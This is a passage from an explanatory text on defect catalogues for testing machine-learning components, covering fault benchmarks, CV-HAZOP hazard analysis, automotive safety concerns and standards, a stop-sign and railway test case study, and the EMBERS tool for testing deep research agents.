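| "Other sign" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,980 |
| "Stop sign" | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If the loss function counts all mistakes equally, training favours the answer "other sign". The recogniser then classifies 99.8% of the images correctly but misses 20% of the stop signs. If a missed stop sign counts 99 times as much, to make up for the rarity of stop signs, training favours the answer "stop sign". The recogniser then misses no stop signs but raises 99 false alarms. The requirement determines which behaviour is a defect, and for a car a missed stop sign is usually the worse mistake.

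The category "wrong loss function" has now become a defect model, which predicts that the recogniser will mistake unclear stop signs for other signs but will seldom do the reverse. To test this prediction, the tester collects stop signs that are distant, blurred or half hidden, because a random sample of 1,000 images with the same mix as the training data would contain only about two such images. The tester also needs clear stop signs and equally blurred images of other signs for comparison.

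The direction of the errors helps with the diagnosis. If the recogniser confuses blurred signs equally often in both directions, the blur may hide too much. If it misses many blurred stop signs but rarely reports one that isn't there, the more likely cause is the loss function or a shortage of stop signs in the training data. The test can't distinguish these two defects because they produce the same pattern. Retraining with a different loss function or with more stop signs should remove the pattern in either case, so the developers can repair the component even if the tester never learns which defect it had.

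### How real the collected faults are

To try defect-finding tools on real examples, researchers have assembled fault benchmarks, which pair faulty programs with repaired versions. Morovati and colleagues built one called defect4ML, with 62 bugs from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow. Only about 5% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3% of those from Stack Overflow were reproducible. None of the bugs that Humbatova and colleagues had collected passed the defect4ML filters, which excluded old versions of Python and reports that didn't say which other software the program needed.

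Defect4ML covers 30 types of bug from the taxonomy, but Morovati and colleagues limited it to program code and left out defects in data. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts a selection of the benchmark's faults by taxonomy category. Because of that limit, the category for training data quality has no entries, while training settings such as the learning rate have seven and activation functions, which shape each neuron's output, have five.

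Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, audited defect4ML and four other benchmarks, which together contain 490 faults. They set aside 185 of these for reasons such as dead links, questions that described no fault, and pairs in which the faulty and repaired programs were identical. They checked the remaining 305 against four conditions:

1. The faulty program matches the one in the original report.
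2. The repair matches the one in the original report.
3. The training data match those in the original report.
4. The training data are realistic, and not just random numbers.

One example breaks the third condition. A developer had asked on Stack Overflow why a network always predicted zero when the true value was negative. The accepted answer was that the last layer used a function that turns every negative number into zero. The original data came from a file on the toxicity of phenols. Instead of using that file, the benchmark trains the network on the list of true values that the developer had posted to illustrate the error, cut into eight columns. The benchmark therefore contains none of the original network's input data.

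Both the faulty program and the repair matched the source in 127 of the 305 cases (41.6%). Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. One benchmark lowers this figure considerably because it consists entirely of tensor-shape faults, for which the training data hardly matter. Only one of its 142 eligible faults met every condition, compared with 46 of 163 (about 28%) in the other four benchmarks. Defect4ML had the highest share, with 29 of 68.

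Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the faults. They dropped the two training-data conditions for the tensor-shape benchmark, which left 90 candidates in total, and ran each faulty and repaired program 20 times. They reproduced 49 faults, 46 of which behaved consistently in every run. These 49 included 29 of the 44 candidates from the tensor-shape benchmark but only 20 of the 46 from the others.

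Part of the difference may come from the strict criterion for faults that only reduce performance. The worst run of the repaired program had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, so a modest but real improvement could fail. Even so, the repair made no statistically significant difference in nine of the 29 candidates from defect4ML, and it made the network worse in two. Tests of the trained component would be unlikely to find a defect whose repair has no measurable effect.

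For the newer benchmark *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) gathered 770 bugs from 105 projects and reproduced 652 of them (84.7%). They selected reports that contained enough information to work with, and counted a bug as reproduced if the faulty program showed the reported behaviour in three runs. They didn't require the repaired program to perform better, so their success rate and the 54% of Jahangirova and colleagues measure different things. Shah and colleagues also quote the audit's results as 18.5% and 52%, but its version of October 2026 gives 15.4% and 54%.

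### Whose defects, and how much harm

Most of the catalogued defects come from projects in which a failure would not hurt anyone. Of the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed, 84% came from Stack Overflow, and the most common realistic dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits often used by beginners. A company that builds braking systems or medical scanners has little reason to publish its defects. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) surveys 151 collections of software defects, of which 14 concern machine learning and three concern autonomous systems.

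In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes from the public records of two large self-driving projects, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. Some of the bugs had affected how the car handled obstacles, traffic lights or lanes. The root causes include faulty logic, wrong calculations and missing conditions, but the list has no category for training data or network training.

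The networks in these cars may still have had such defects. Chen and colleagues considered only repairs that changed a single file, and they looked for causes in the code. A team that improves its pedestrian detector by collecting images and retraining may never record the work as a bug fix. The best public records from a safety-critical field are therefore of little help with problems in training data, which developers surveyed by Humbatova and colleagues rated as critical more often than any other group of problems. Tools such as DeepCrime, which inserts defects into networks, take their defects from such catalogues and can have the same gap.

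The counts are also a poor measure of risk. Shah and colleagues warn that the mix of faults in their benchmark doesn't show how common each type is in AI software generally. Even a perfect count of defects wouldn't show how often each one makes a component fail in use. Wrong tensor shapes are the most common defect in the written records, but they usually stop the program on the developer's own computer, while wrong labels on a few hundred pedestrians could stay in a product for years.

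Testers can still use these catalogues as checklists of causes, but they have to judge the consequences themselves or take them from hazard-based lists, which start from possible accidents. The closest this literature comes to a ranking by severity is the survey by Humbatova and colleagues, in which developers rated how severe they found each problem. Some of those who answered "critical" may have been thinking of lost training time rather than injuries to people.

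## Defect catalogues built from safety analysis

Safety engineers often can't wait for a record of past failures, because the first failure of a chemical plant or a self-driving car may kill someone. Instead, they study the planned system and work out what could go wrong. For a network that processes camera images, they start from the scene, the light and the camera rather than from developers' mistakes. Many entries in their catalogues are therefore conditions a tester can photograph, such as fog or glare.

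### Guide words

HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) is a widely used method that the chemical company ICI developed in the early 1970s. As *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) explains, a team from several disciplines combines a part of the system with one of its parameters and a guide word, and asks what the combination would mean. For example, "valve", "flow" and "too much" describe a valve that lets too much through. The team goes through the combinations one by one, so it also considers deviations that none of its members has ever seen.

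Each field needs its own guide words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, on a robot that assists in breast imaging. SHARD's guide word "value" originally meant data with a wrong value. The study extends it to physical output, so it also covers a robot pressing too hard.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in general in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They first modelled how information about a scene reaches an algorithm. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. Anything that loses information along this path counts as a hazard. They divided the path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium, the individual object, the relations between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics,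 its electronics, and the algorithm.

Each location has parameters, which for the medium are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The team combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, giving 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words are standard ones, such as "no", "more" and "part of", and the other ten deal with space and time, such as "close" and "faster". At least three authors covered each location, and the contributors then compared their interpretations. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings. The table shows four entries in simplified form.

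| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm can't match points between two images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
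| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

### From an entry to a test requirement

Combining the medium, its transparency and the guide word "less" gives a generic entry, a medium that is optically thicker than expected, which is too vague to test. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, warn that different analysts may read the same generic entry in very different ways, so they have the team agree on what a test image must show. For stereo vision, in which an algorithm works out distances using images from two cameras side by side, they specified fog or haze that reduces visibility depending on the distance from the observer.

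The mention of distance matters for the stop-sign recogniser too. Suppose its ODD includes fog with a visibility of 100 metres or more, where visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. The car drives at 50 km/h, needs one second to react and then brakes at a gentle 3 m/s². It travels about 46 metres before it stops, so the recogniser has to report the sign from at least that far away. In even fog, the share of contrast that remains is

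0.05^(distance / visibility)

At 46 metres, a sign keeps about half its contrast if visibility is 200 metres, a quarter if it is 100 metres, and 6% if it is 50 metres. The tester can now require the recogniser to report stop signs 46 metres away, in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, with the reliability set in the acceptance criterion. If the requirement omitted the distance, a tester might photograph a sign from 10 metres in the same fog. That sign would keep three quarters of its contrast, and the recogniser could pass the test even though the car needs to detect the sign from much farther away. A miss at a visibility of 50 metres wouldn't violate the requirement, because such fog is outside the ODD.

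### Finding the gaps in a test set

A tester can also measure the adequacy of an existing test set by checking what share of the relevant hazards it contains. For stereo vision, six experts judged 289 of the 947 generic entries relevant and 552 irrelevant. They couldn't decide on the other 106 from the images alone.

The 2017 study merged duplicates and dropped extreme cases, which left 117 hazards. Zendel and colleagues then searched several popular stereo datasets for these hazards. They identified 48 and found no examples of 50 others, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one lens, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. An algorithm could therefore score well on all these datasets without being tested on images from a camera with one muddy lens.

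Testers can feasibly cover each hazard once, but not every combination of hazards. Ten hazards, each with three levels of severity (none, low and high), can combine in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes this combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to using CV-HAZOP as a coverage measure, and mentions a proposal to rate how critical each hazard is, which would let testers start with the worst ones. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the HAZOP itself also becomes unmanageable if the team considers too many deviations, and the whole analysis depends on which parameters the team chose at the start.

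### Measured effects of the listed hazards

A hazard that experts identify may be harmless to an algorithm. To check, Zendel and colleagues had the experts outline hazardous areas in three stereo datasets, then ran six conventional stereo algorithms on the images. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the outlined areas as in the full images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the full images, so the small size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

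The listed hazards are therefore real difficulties. The experiment doesn't show that the experts needed the list, because no comparison group marked difficult areas from experience alone. The results for the KITTI dataset are also uncertain. Its reference distances come from a laser scanner that has trouble with some of the same hazards, such as reflections and very dark materials, and they cover only 37% of the outlined pixels.

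*WildDash* extended the idea to neural networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. Its creators grouped the relevant entries into ten hazards and looked for them in dashcam videos on YouTube. They rated each hazard in each image as absent, low or high. The test set has 141 such images, plus 15 on which a network ought to admit defeat, such as an aquarium or an upside-down street. The WildDash website calculates the impact of a hazard as

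impact = min(score at low, score at high) / max(score at none, score at low) − 1

For overexposure, one network's mean intersection over union was 32.2% without the hazard, 23.5% at low severity and 17.0% at high severity. The impact is 17.0 / 32.2 − 1, or −47%. For blur, the scores were 31.0%, 28.6% and 32.8%. The formula gives an impact of −8%, even though the network did best on the most blurred images. Because the formula uses the lower of the low- and high-severity scores, random variation can look like harm, and that variation is large with 141 images.

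*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents a larger successor, which has 5,032 images and adds significance tests. The study's score, panoptic quality, combines how many objects and regions a network finds with how well their outlines match. The researchers tested one network before and after extra training that included images with these hazards. The table gives the six largest impacts.

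| Hazard | Impact before extra training | Impact after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered or altered road surface | −46.6% | −21.0% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | −30.0% | −14.8% |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | −28.7% | −26.3% |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | −11.0% |
| Blur | −22.6% | −15.5% |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | −6.7% |

Before the extra training, all six effects were statistically significant, and five would remain so under a stricter threshold that accounts for the ten tests. Among the other four hazards, only occlusion had a significant effect, and it was small. This is good evidence that a list that started from experts and guide words can predict where a network will perform badly. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the images with and without a hazard show different places. Snow-covered roads may also be narrower or more remote, for example.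 Sahu and Carlan avoided this problem by adding artificial snow to otherwise unchanged scenes.

The second column gives some hints about the defects behind the failures. Extra training more than halved the impact of altered road surfaces, so a lack of such images was probably much of the problem. It hardly changed the impact of a dirty windscreen, although more than a third of the images in the dataset have at least a slight windscreen problem. The dirt may hide too much of the scene, in which case a wiper would help more than further training. The extra training raised the network's overall score from 37.6% to 42.2% on the difficult images but lowered it from 35.1% to 34.1% on the dataset it had originally learned from.

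### Lists of safety concerns

CV-HAZOP entries mostly describe the world and the camera. Engineers at the car supplier Bosch started instead from the properties of neural networks. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine "safety concerns", which are either direct causes of a functional insufficiency or properties that make safety hard to assess. The example checks in the last column below are not part of that list.

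| Concern | Example | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data don't represent the real world | The camera sits at a different angle in some car models | Compare the data with the ODD |
| The world changes | New vehicles look different | Repeat the tests on fresh recordings |
| Nobody can explain the network's decisions | Engineers can't trace an error to its cause | No direct test |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | A dangerous scene never came up in test drives | Test the rare scenes that experts can name |
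| Confidence values are unreliable | The network is almost certain of a wrong answer | Check that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
| The network is brittle | Noise or a printed pattern changes the output | Make small changes to images it gets right |
| Test data resemble training data too closely | Neighbouring video frames end up in both sets | Look for shared recordings and places |
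| Labels are poor | Annotators overlooked pedestrians | Have a second person label a sample |
| Scores ignore safety | A missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as one directly ahead | Weight errors by distance and speed |

Some of these are flaws in the testing rather than in the component. If the test set contains near-copies of training images, the network's score will be too high, even though the network itself is no worse. A tester should rule out such flaws before trusting any other result.

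Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expanded the list to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. The groups are meant to help a company assign each concern to the right team. The new version also separates two ways in which data can stop matching reality, one of which is that the world changes. For instance, electric scooters are missing from many datasets, and a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

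Abrecht and colleagues argue that the same wrong output can have different causes, which need different remedies. Burton builds this into the causal model, which traces the chain from cause to failure. In a sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, missed pedestrians appear in two rows. In the first, the network lacks robustness, so minor changes to the input can make its output wrong. The remedy is to train it on altered images, and the tester measures how large a change it can tolerate. In the second, the network fails to generalise, partly because nobody fully specified the conditions. The remedy is a more balanced training set, and the tester measures how much of the ODD the data cover.

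An engineer can follow the chain forwards, from a suspected weakness to the errors it could cause and then to tests, or backwards, from an observed failure to its possible causes. A catalogue of conditions such as CV-HAZOP supplies the triggering conditions in the middle of the chain, and a list of concerns supplies causes and weaknesses.

### What the standards leave open

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on functional insufficiencies, uses almost the same chain. Abrecht and colleagues summarise the standard as sorting scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and must monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Burton adds that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are measurable results that support that criterion.

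The 2019 edition names some triggering conditions, including visual hazards such as overexposure and weather, according to *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. But these are conditions in the scene, and the developer still has to settle much of the detail. As in Burton's pedestrian example, the developer has to set the distances and tolerable error rates and find the conditions that could make the detector miss somebody. A catalogue is a practical starting point for that search.

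ISO 21448 applies to automated driving in general, while ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues count ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards inspired by the idea of safety concerns. While it was still a draft, Burton urged that it refer to a causal model of safety, and proposed the same for ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI in safety-critical systems more widely. A shared model would help engineers explain how a test relates to a hazard, but they would still have to decide which conditions to test for, such as fog or mud on the lens.

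### The two kinds of catalogue compared

Safety analysis and developers' experience produce different kinds of entries.

| | Catalogues from developers' records and interviews | Catalogues from safety analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Bug reports, code changes and developers' memories | Experts' reasoning about the task, the scene, the camera and the network |
| Unit | A cause, such as an unsuitable loss function | A condition such as fog, or a general concern such as brittleness |
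| What a tester gets from an entry | A place to look in the code, data or training, and sometimes the inputs to try | A description of a test image, or a property to measure |
| What is missed | Problems that nobody reports, and the harm they could do | Most programming errors, and conditions that nobody imagined |

The two kinds of catalogue work best in sequence. If the recogniser fails the fog test, the tester knows the condition under which it fails but not the defect responsible. The taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues lists possible defects, such as too little training data or missing augmentation, and the developers can try the matching repairs. A tester with only that taxonomy would know that data might be missing but would still have to think of fog. Like the developers' records, safety analysis doesn't show how often a catalogue entry leads to a failure on the road.

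### What nobody thought of

The main objection to any such list is that it can't contain what nobody thought of. Guide words reduce this problem by leading experts to combinations they might never have considered. But the experts can only vary the parameters they have chosen, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters.

Making the entries broader doesn't solve this, because a list can be complete in a broad sense without telling testers what to test. The guide word "other than", applied to an object, covers the appearance of something completely unexpected, so in that sense CV-HAZOP included electric scooters before they became common. But no tester could have known from such an entry to photograph scooters.

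Zendel and colleagues reply that the checklist isn't final. They planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in operation, and invited others to contribute. The monitoring that ISO 21448 requires could supply such lessons, and a recall can also reveal a missing entry. This approach is reasonable for conditions that cause many minor errors before a serious one, but poor for a rare condition whose first appearance is a fatal crash. It also works only if somebody identifies the condition behind the failure and reports it outside the company.

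Willers and colleagues raise a harder version of the objection. People describe a difficult scene in terms of light, weather and objects, but a network responds to patterns of pixel values. A scene that looks ordinary to every expert may be critical for the network, and no guide word would lead the experts to it. The WildDash results show that human categories capture a good deal of what makes a network perform badly, but they can't show how much those categories miss, because the researchers measured only the hazards they had named. Willers and colleagues therefore propose a second step after the experts have specified the data. Another network compresses the images into a smaller set of numbers, and engineers sample from these to find kinds of image that the experts' description left out.

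## Case studies: turning a defect class into test data

Turning a catalogue entry such as "snow" into a test requires images with snow in them. The tester also has to decide which other conditions those images should include and how many images are enough. Sahu and Carlan, of Edge Case Research, proposed a procedure for these decisions and tried it on the stop-sign recogniser and the railway network.

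### Four steps

The engineers start with an initial test set and safety requirements for the whole system. They also need some data metrics, which are numbers that describe a dataset, such as the share of the ODD's weather conditions that it contains. They then go through four steps:

1. Choose a data metric, or a method for altering data, and identify the defect class that it addresses.
2. Measure the metric or apply the method. If the result falls short of a target derived from the safety requirements, add new data.
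3. Test the component on the new data. If its performance falls, keep the data as good tests. Engineers can set a minimum fall and discard data that don't reach it.
4. Repeat the steps with another metric to reach another defect class.

Sahu and Carlan call the performance score in the third step a fitness function because it rates how well the data challenge the component. They took their metrics from nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolbox from the Bavarian state research institute fortiss. The paper *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes tools for each stage of a network's life, and Sahu and Carlan used four of them.

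| Stage | Tool | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Scenario coverage | Conditions in the ODD are missing from the data |
| Training and validation | Perturbation loss | Noise, weather effects or deliberate changes to an image upset the network |
| Testing | Neuron activation coverage | The test set never triggers some combinations of learned features |
| Operation | Runtime monitor | An input is unlike the training data |

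### Counting pairs of conditions

Scenario coverage relies on a measure called k-projection coverage, which Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka introduced in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to avoid testing every combination of conditions, because 20 conditions with three values each have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Their measure considers only k conditions at a time. In its simplest form it is

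coverage = (combinations of k values that occur in the data) / (combinations of k values that are possible)

where each of the k values belongs to a different condition. With k = 2 the measure counts pairs, and the 20 conditions have only 1,710 of these.

Suppose the ODD of a driving component lists three kinds of weather (sun, rain and fog), two kinds of light (day and night) and two kinds of road (straight and curve). These values form 16 pairs (six of weather and light, six of weather and road, and four of light and road), and six images can cover all of them.

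| Image | Weather | Light | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sun | Day | Straight |
| 2 | Sun | Night | Curve |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Curve |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Straight |
| 5 | Fog | Day | Straight |
| 6 | Fog | Night | Curve |

A smaller set would miss at least one pair, because each image contains only one of the six pairs of weather and light. If the engineers forget to list fog, only 12 pairs remain, and the first four images cover them all, so the test set scores 100%. With fog on the list, the same four images would score 75%. Engineers can therefore use the measure to find gaps in the data, but not to find conditions missing from the list.

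Pair coverage also does not require tests for defects that need three conditions at once. None of the six images shows a curve in fog by day, so the tests could miss a network that fails only under those conditions. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single image is enough to cover a critical pair, and they suggest checking how many images each condition has. Engineers can also require more images by giving each value a weight, as the original definition allows. If fog has a weight of 3 and night a weight of 2, full coverage requires six images of fog at night.

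When test images lack some pairs of conditions, a program can work out which new scene would cover the most missing pairs. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka demonstrated this with six conditions, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether a vehicle was ahead. They started with five images and created six more in a driving simulator, which covered every remaining pair except an impossible one, driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. Sahu and Carlan warn that a program may suggest scenes that hardly ever occur, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They recommend filtering the suggestions by how likely each scene is and how hard it would be to photograph.

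### Stop signs

For the stop-sign recogniser, Sahu and Carlan used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The ODD included all weather, but the data didn't cover snow, so they added artificial snow to the images. They also tried two other ways of making test data.

| Test data | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | False negative rate | 3.33% |
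| Images with artificial snow | False negative rate | 32.6% |
| Images synthesised to fill gaps in neuron activation | False negative rate | 98.33% |
| Images altered so that the network would report a stop sign | False positive rate | 25.82% |

The last row comes from the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate attempt to mislead the network. The method calculates which way to change each pixel to move the network's output towards a chosen wrong answer. About a quarter of the altered images made the recogniser report a stop sign that wasn't there.

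The third row depends on a version of pair coverage for neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, treat each neuron in a chosen layer as a condition with two values, on and off. A layer of 84 neurons has 3,486 pairs, each with four possible combinations, which gives 13,944 combinations to cover. Neurons near the output tend to respond to high-level features, so an untested combination may correspond to an untested kind of scene.

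Sahu and Carlan synthesised images that produced the missing combinations, and the recogniser failed on 98.33% of them. This is the most dramatic result in the study but also the hardest to interpret. Some combinations may never occur with a real sign. For instance, if one neuron responds to eight-sided signs and another to triangular ones, an image that activates both may not look like any road sign. Sahu and Carlan cite the toolbox paper for the synthesis method, but that paper doesn't explain it. Without examples of the images, readers can't tell whether the recogniser has a serious defect or the stop signs are no longer recognisable.

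The result for snow is more useful because snow lies within the ODD and drivers do meet snowy signs.

### Railway tracks

Sahu and Carlan reduced the railway network to fit into 8 GB of graphics memory, then trained it on 4,200 images taken from trains and trams, from the public dataset RailSem19. The network reached a mean intersection over union of 57.68% on 1,000 test images.

Pair coverage was 99.71%, with 712 of 714 pairs present. But Sahu and Carlan had selected the labels by hand, and the only weather labels in the test images were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the score fell to 43.87%. A tester relying on the coverage figure would have stopped before trying fog. CV-HAZOP, the guide-word catalogue for computer vision, could have supplied the missing fog label.

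Sahu and Carlan don't report the results for each class separately, so the fall of almost 14 points doesn't show whether the network could no longer recognize the rails.

They also added random noise to each pixel to imitate a noisy camera sensor, and the score fell below 5%. If the average covers the 20 labels they list, a network that gave every pixel the same label could score almost as well, so the noise made the output practically useless. Whether this matters depends on how noisy the camera's images become in the dark or as the sensor ages. Engineers would have to measure that noise and repeat the test at the same level.

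The paper contains some small inconsistencies, none of which changes the direction of a result. The score with noise is 4.83% in a table and 4.93% in the text, and the score without noise or fog is 57.68% in one comparison and 57.89% in the other. A table heading refers to a five-step process, but the paper describes four steps. In the text, the false negative rate for stop signs "dropped" to 32.6%, although it had risen.

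### A monitor for what the tests leave out

The runtime monitor that Sahu and Carlan propose for untested inputs follows a design in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018). After training, a program runs the training images through the network again and, for each image the network classifies correctly, records the pattern of on and off neurons in a layer near the output. In use, the monitor compares the pattern for a new image with the recorded patterns for the class the network chose. It raises a warning if the new pattern differs from every recorded one in more than a set number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues tried several settings of a monitor for stop signs.

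| Neurons allowed to differ | Images that caused a warning | Share of these that the network had misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. If that is the right number, the strictest setting produced 79 warnings, eight of them for real errors, and the loosest produced 11 warnings, six of them for real errors. The loosest setting therefore avoided most of the false warnings and still caught most of the errors the strictest one caught. These images resembled the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor behaves in snow.

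Sahu and Carlan tested the monitor in snow. Among the images it let through, the false negative rate was 7.9%, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. They don't report how many images it blocked, but the two rates imply a minimum. Of 1,000 snowy stop signs, the recogniser would miss 326 and recognise 674. To bring the rate down to 7.9%, the monitor would have to block at least 268 of the misses, leaving 58 misses among 732 signs. If it also blocked some correct results, the total would be higher. The car would therefore receive a warning instead of a result for at least 27% of snowy stop signs, and it would need a safe way to respond each time, such as slowing down.

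The monitor was much less effective against the adversarial attack, reducing the false positive rate only from 25.82% to 22.5% (22.4% according to the text). This may be because the attack pushes the neurons into patterns typical of stop signs, so the monitor detects nothing unfamiliar.

Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures that the monitor misses in operation, and adding those failures to the next test set. However, somebody has to notice the failures first, because images from a moving car come without labels.

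### Harder images or a new defect

Under the third step of the procedure, any data that lowers performance counts as a good test. Lower performance shows that the new images are harder, but a defect in the component is only one possible reason. If a tester covered every stop sign with a black square, the false negative rate would rise to about 100% and the images would count as excellent tests. The procedure therefore also needs to check whether a person can still read the sign and whether the condition occurs in the ODD. Sahu and Carlan recommend the second check for adversarial images but don't report having people look at the snowy signs.

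Developers also can't tell from the scores how many defects the tests exposed. The recogniser's failures in snow and under attack might have a single cause, such as a reliance on fine details that almost any disturbance destroys. Developers could find out by retraining the network on snowy images and repeating the adversarial test. If both kinds of failure became rarer, the two tests had probably exposed the same defect. Sahu and Carlan didn't retrain either network, and they conclude cautiously that the new data uncover functional insufficiencies. That is a fair description of the snow result if the signs were still readable.

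Another problem is that the available tools determine which defects a tester looks for, because this procedure defines a data defect class as a data metric that misses its target. Developers often mentioned wrong labels to Humbatova and colleagues, for example, but none of the four tools in the study checks for them. The classes also overlap. The paper's text presents snow as a missing scenario, while a table lists it under perturbation loss.

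Sahu and Carlan accept much of this criticism. They state that the procedure is only as good as its metrics, and that developers in practice choose metrics they have tools or expertise for. They leave how to choose better ones to future work. Starting from a catalogue and looking for a metric for each entry would probably help, because it would show which entries have none.

The paper also acknowledges that it used altered versions of existing images only because resources were limited. It says that a real project would collect data on a test track or in normal operation, and it calls for research into whether synthetic images are good enough. A realistic fog filter, for example, has to account for the distance to each object, and the paper doesn't explain how its filter worked. WildDash avoids this problem by using real dashcam footage.

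The most important omission is a comparison with other ways of choosing tests. Sahu and Carlan describe their approach as a complement to random testing, but they didn't measure what it adds. Comparing false negative rates wouldn't be enough, because new images chosen at random from the same benchmark would give a rate of about 3.33% again. A better experiment would give each method the same number of tests and the same pool of images, including some with snow, and then count the separate weaknesses each method exposed.

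An earlier demonstration suggests that a much simpler method might have worked as well. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg applied seven kinds of disturbance to a network trained on the same traffic-sign benchmark. Haze and fog hardly affected it, but snow and the fast gradient sign method did. A tester could therefore find the weakness to snow by trying every available disturbance, without thinking about defect classes. Defect classes should be more helpful when there are too many disturbances to try, or when testers have to travel to collect each new image.

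The 2025 workshop paper *Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks* uses a separate network to compress each image of a traffic sign or handwritten digit into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. A program then searches for numbers that produce images the tested network gets wrong. This search outperformed a random choice of numbers by a factor of up to 75. The program groups similar failures, and engineers then have to work out what the images in each group have in common. The method doesn't start from a catalogue, but their findings could become new entries in one.

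### Testing AI research agents from a catalogue

A more recent study, *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a catalogue of defects and compares the resulting tests with two alternatives. It tests deep research systems, which are AI agents that split a question into smaller ones, search the web and combine what they find into an answer. These systems aren't safety-critical, because a wrong answer could mislead someone writing a literature review but wouldn't directly injure anybody.

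The researchers collected 1,932 runs of three such systems and drew a random sample of 384 runs that had ended in a wrong answer. In each, they looked for the earliest error the system never corrected. They sorted these errors into nine categories and, for eight of the categories, derived ways to alter a question or search query to provoke the error.

| Defect category | Share of failures | Alteration that should provoke it |
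| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterprets ambiguous wording | 18.8% | Rephrase the question in a misleading way |
| Can't identify something from an indirect description | 10.9% | Replace a name with a description |
| Drops necessary context | 18.5% | Make a qualifier less explicit |
| Overlooks an important clue | 17.4% | Add true but irrelevant background |
| Follows a popular related topic | 4.7% | Mention such a topic in the search |
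| Retrieves the wrong pages because of how the query is worded | 5.7% | Add irrelevant words or use colloquial language |
| Loses the meaning in translation | 2.6% | Use other translations or mix languages |
| Can't read a relevant web page | 11.2% | None, because the researchers attribute this to the web page or browsing tool |
| Fails at a simple last step, such as counting | 10.2% | Add a small calculation |

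In one run, for example, a system had to find out when a film's story takes place. It left the word "setting" out of its search query, which could lead it to the release date instead.

EMBERS, the testing tool built on this catalogue, starts with questions that a system has answered correctly three times in a row, so the original question can't have been too hard. A language model alters each question or one of the later search queries, and uses web searches to check that the correct answer should stay the same. If the system then gives a wrong answer, the test has revealed a failure.

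Li and colleagues compared EMBERS with a method that only paraphrases questions and with DR-Arena, which generates new research tasks from current web pages. Each method had 24 hours for each of 16 combinations of system, language model and question set. EMBERS triggered 8,340 wrong answers, 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena and 7.87 times as many as paraphrasing.

Much of this lead comes from speed. EMBERS ran 3.11 times as many tests as DR-Arena, and its failure rate per test was only about 3% higher. DR-Arena is a poor comparison, though, because human reviewers found that only 28% of its tests preserved what the original question asked for. The researchers still marked the answers against the original solution, so many of DR-Arena's apparent failures may have been correct answers to a different question.

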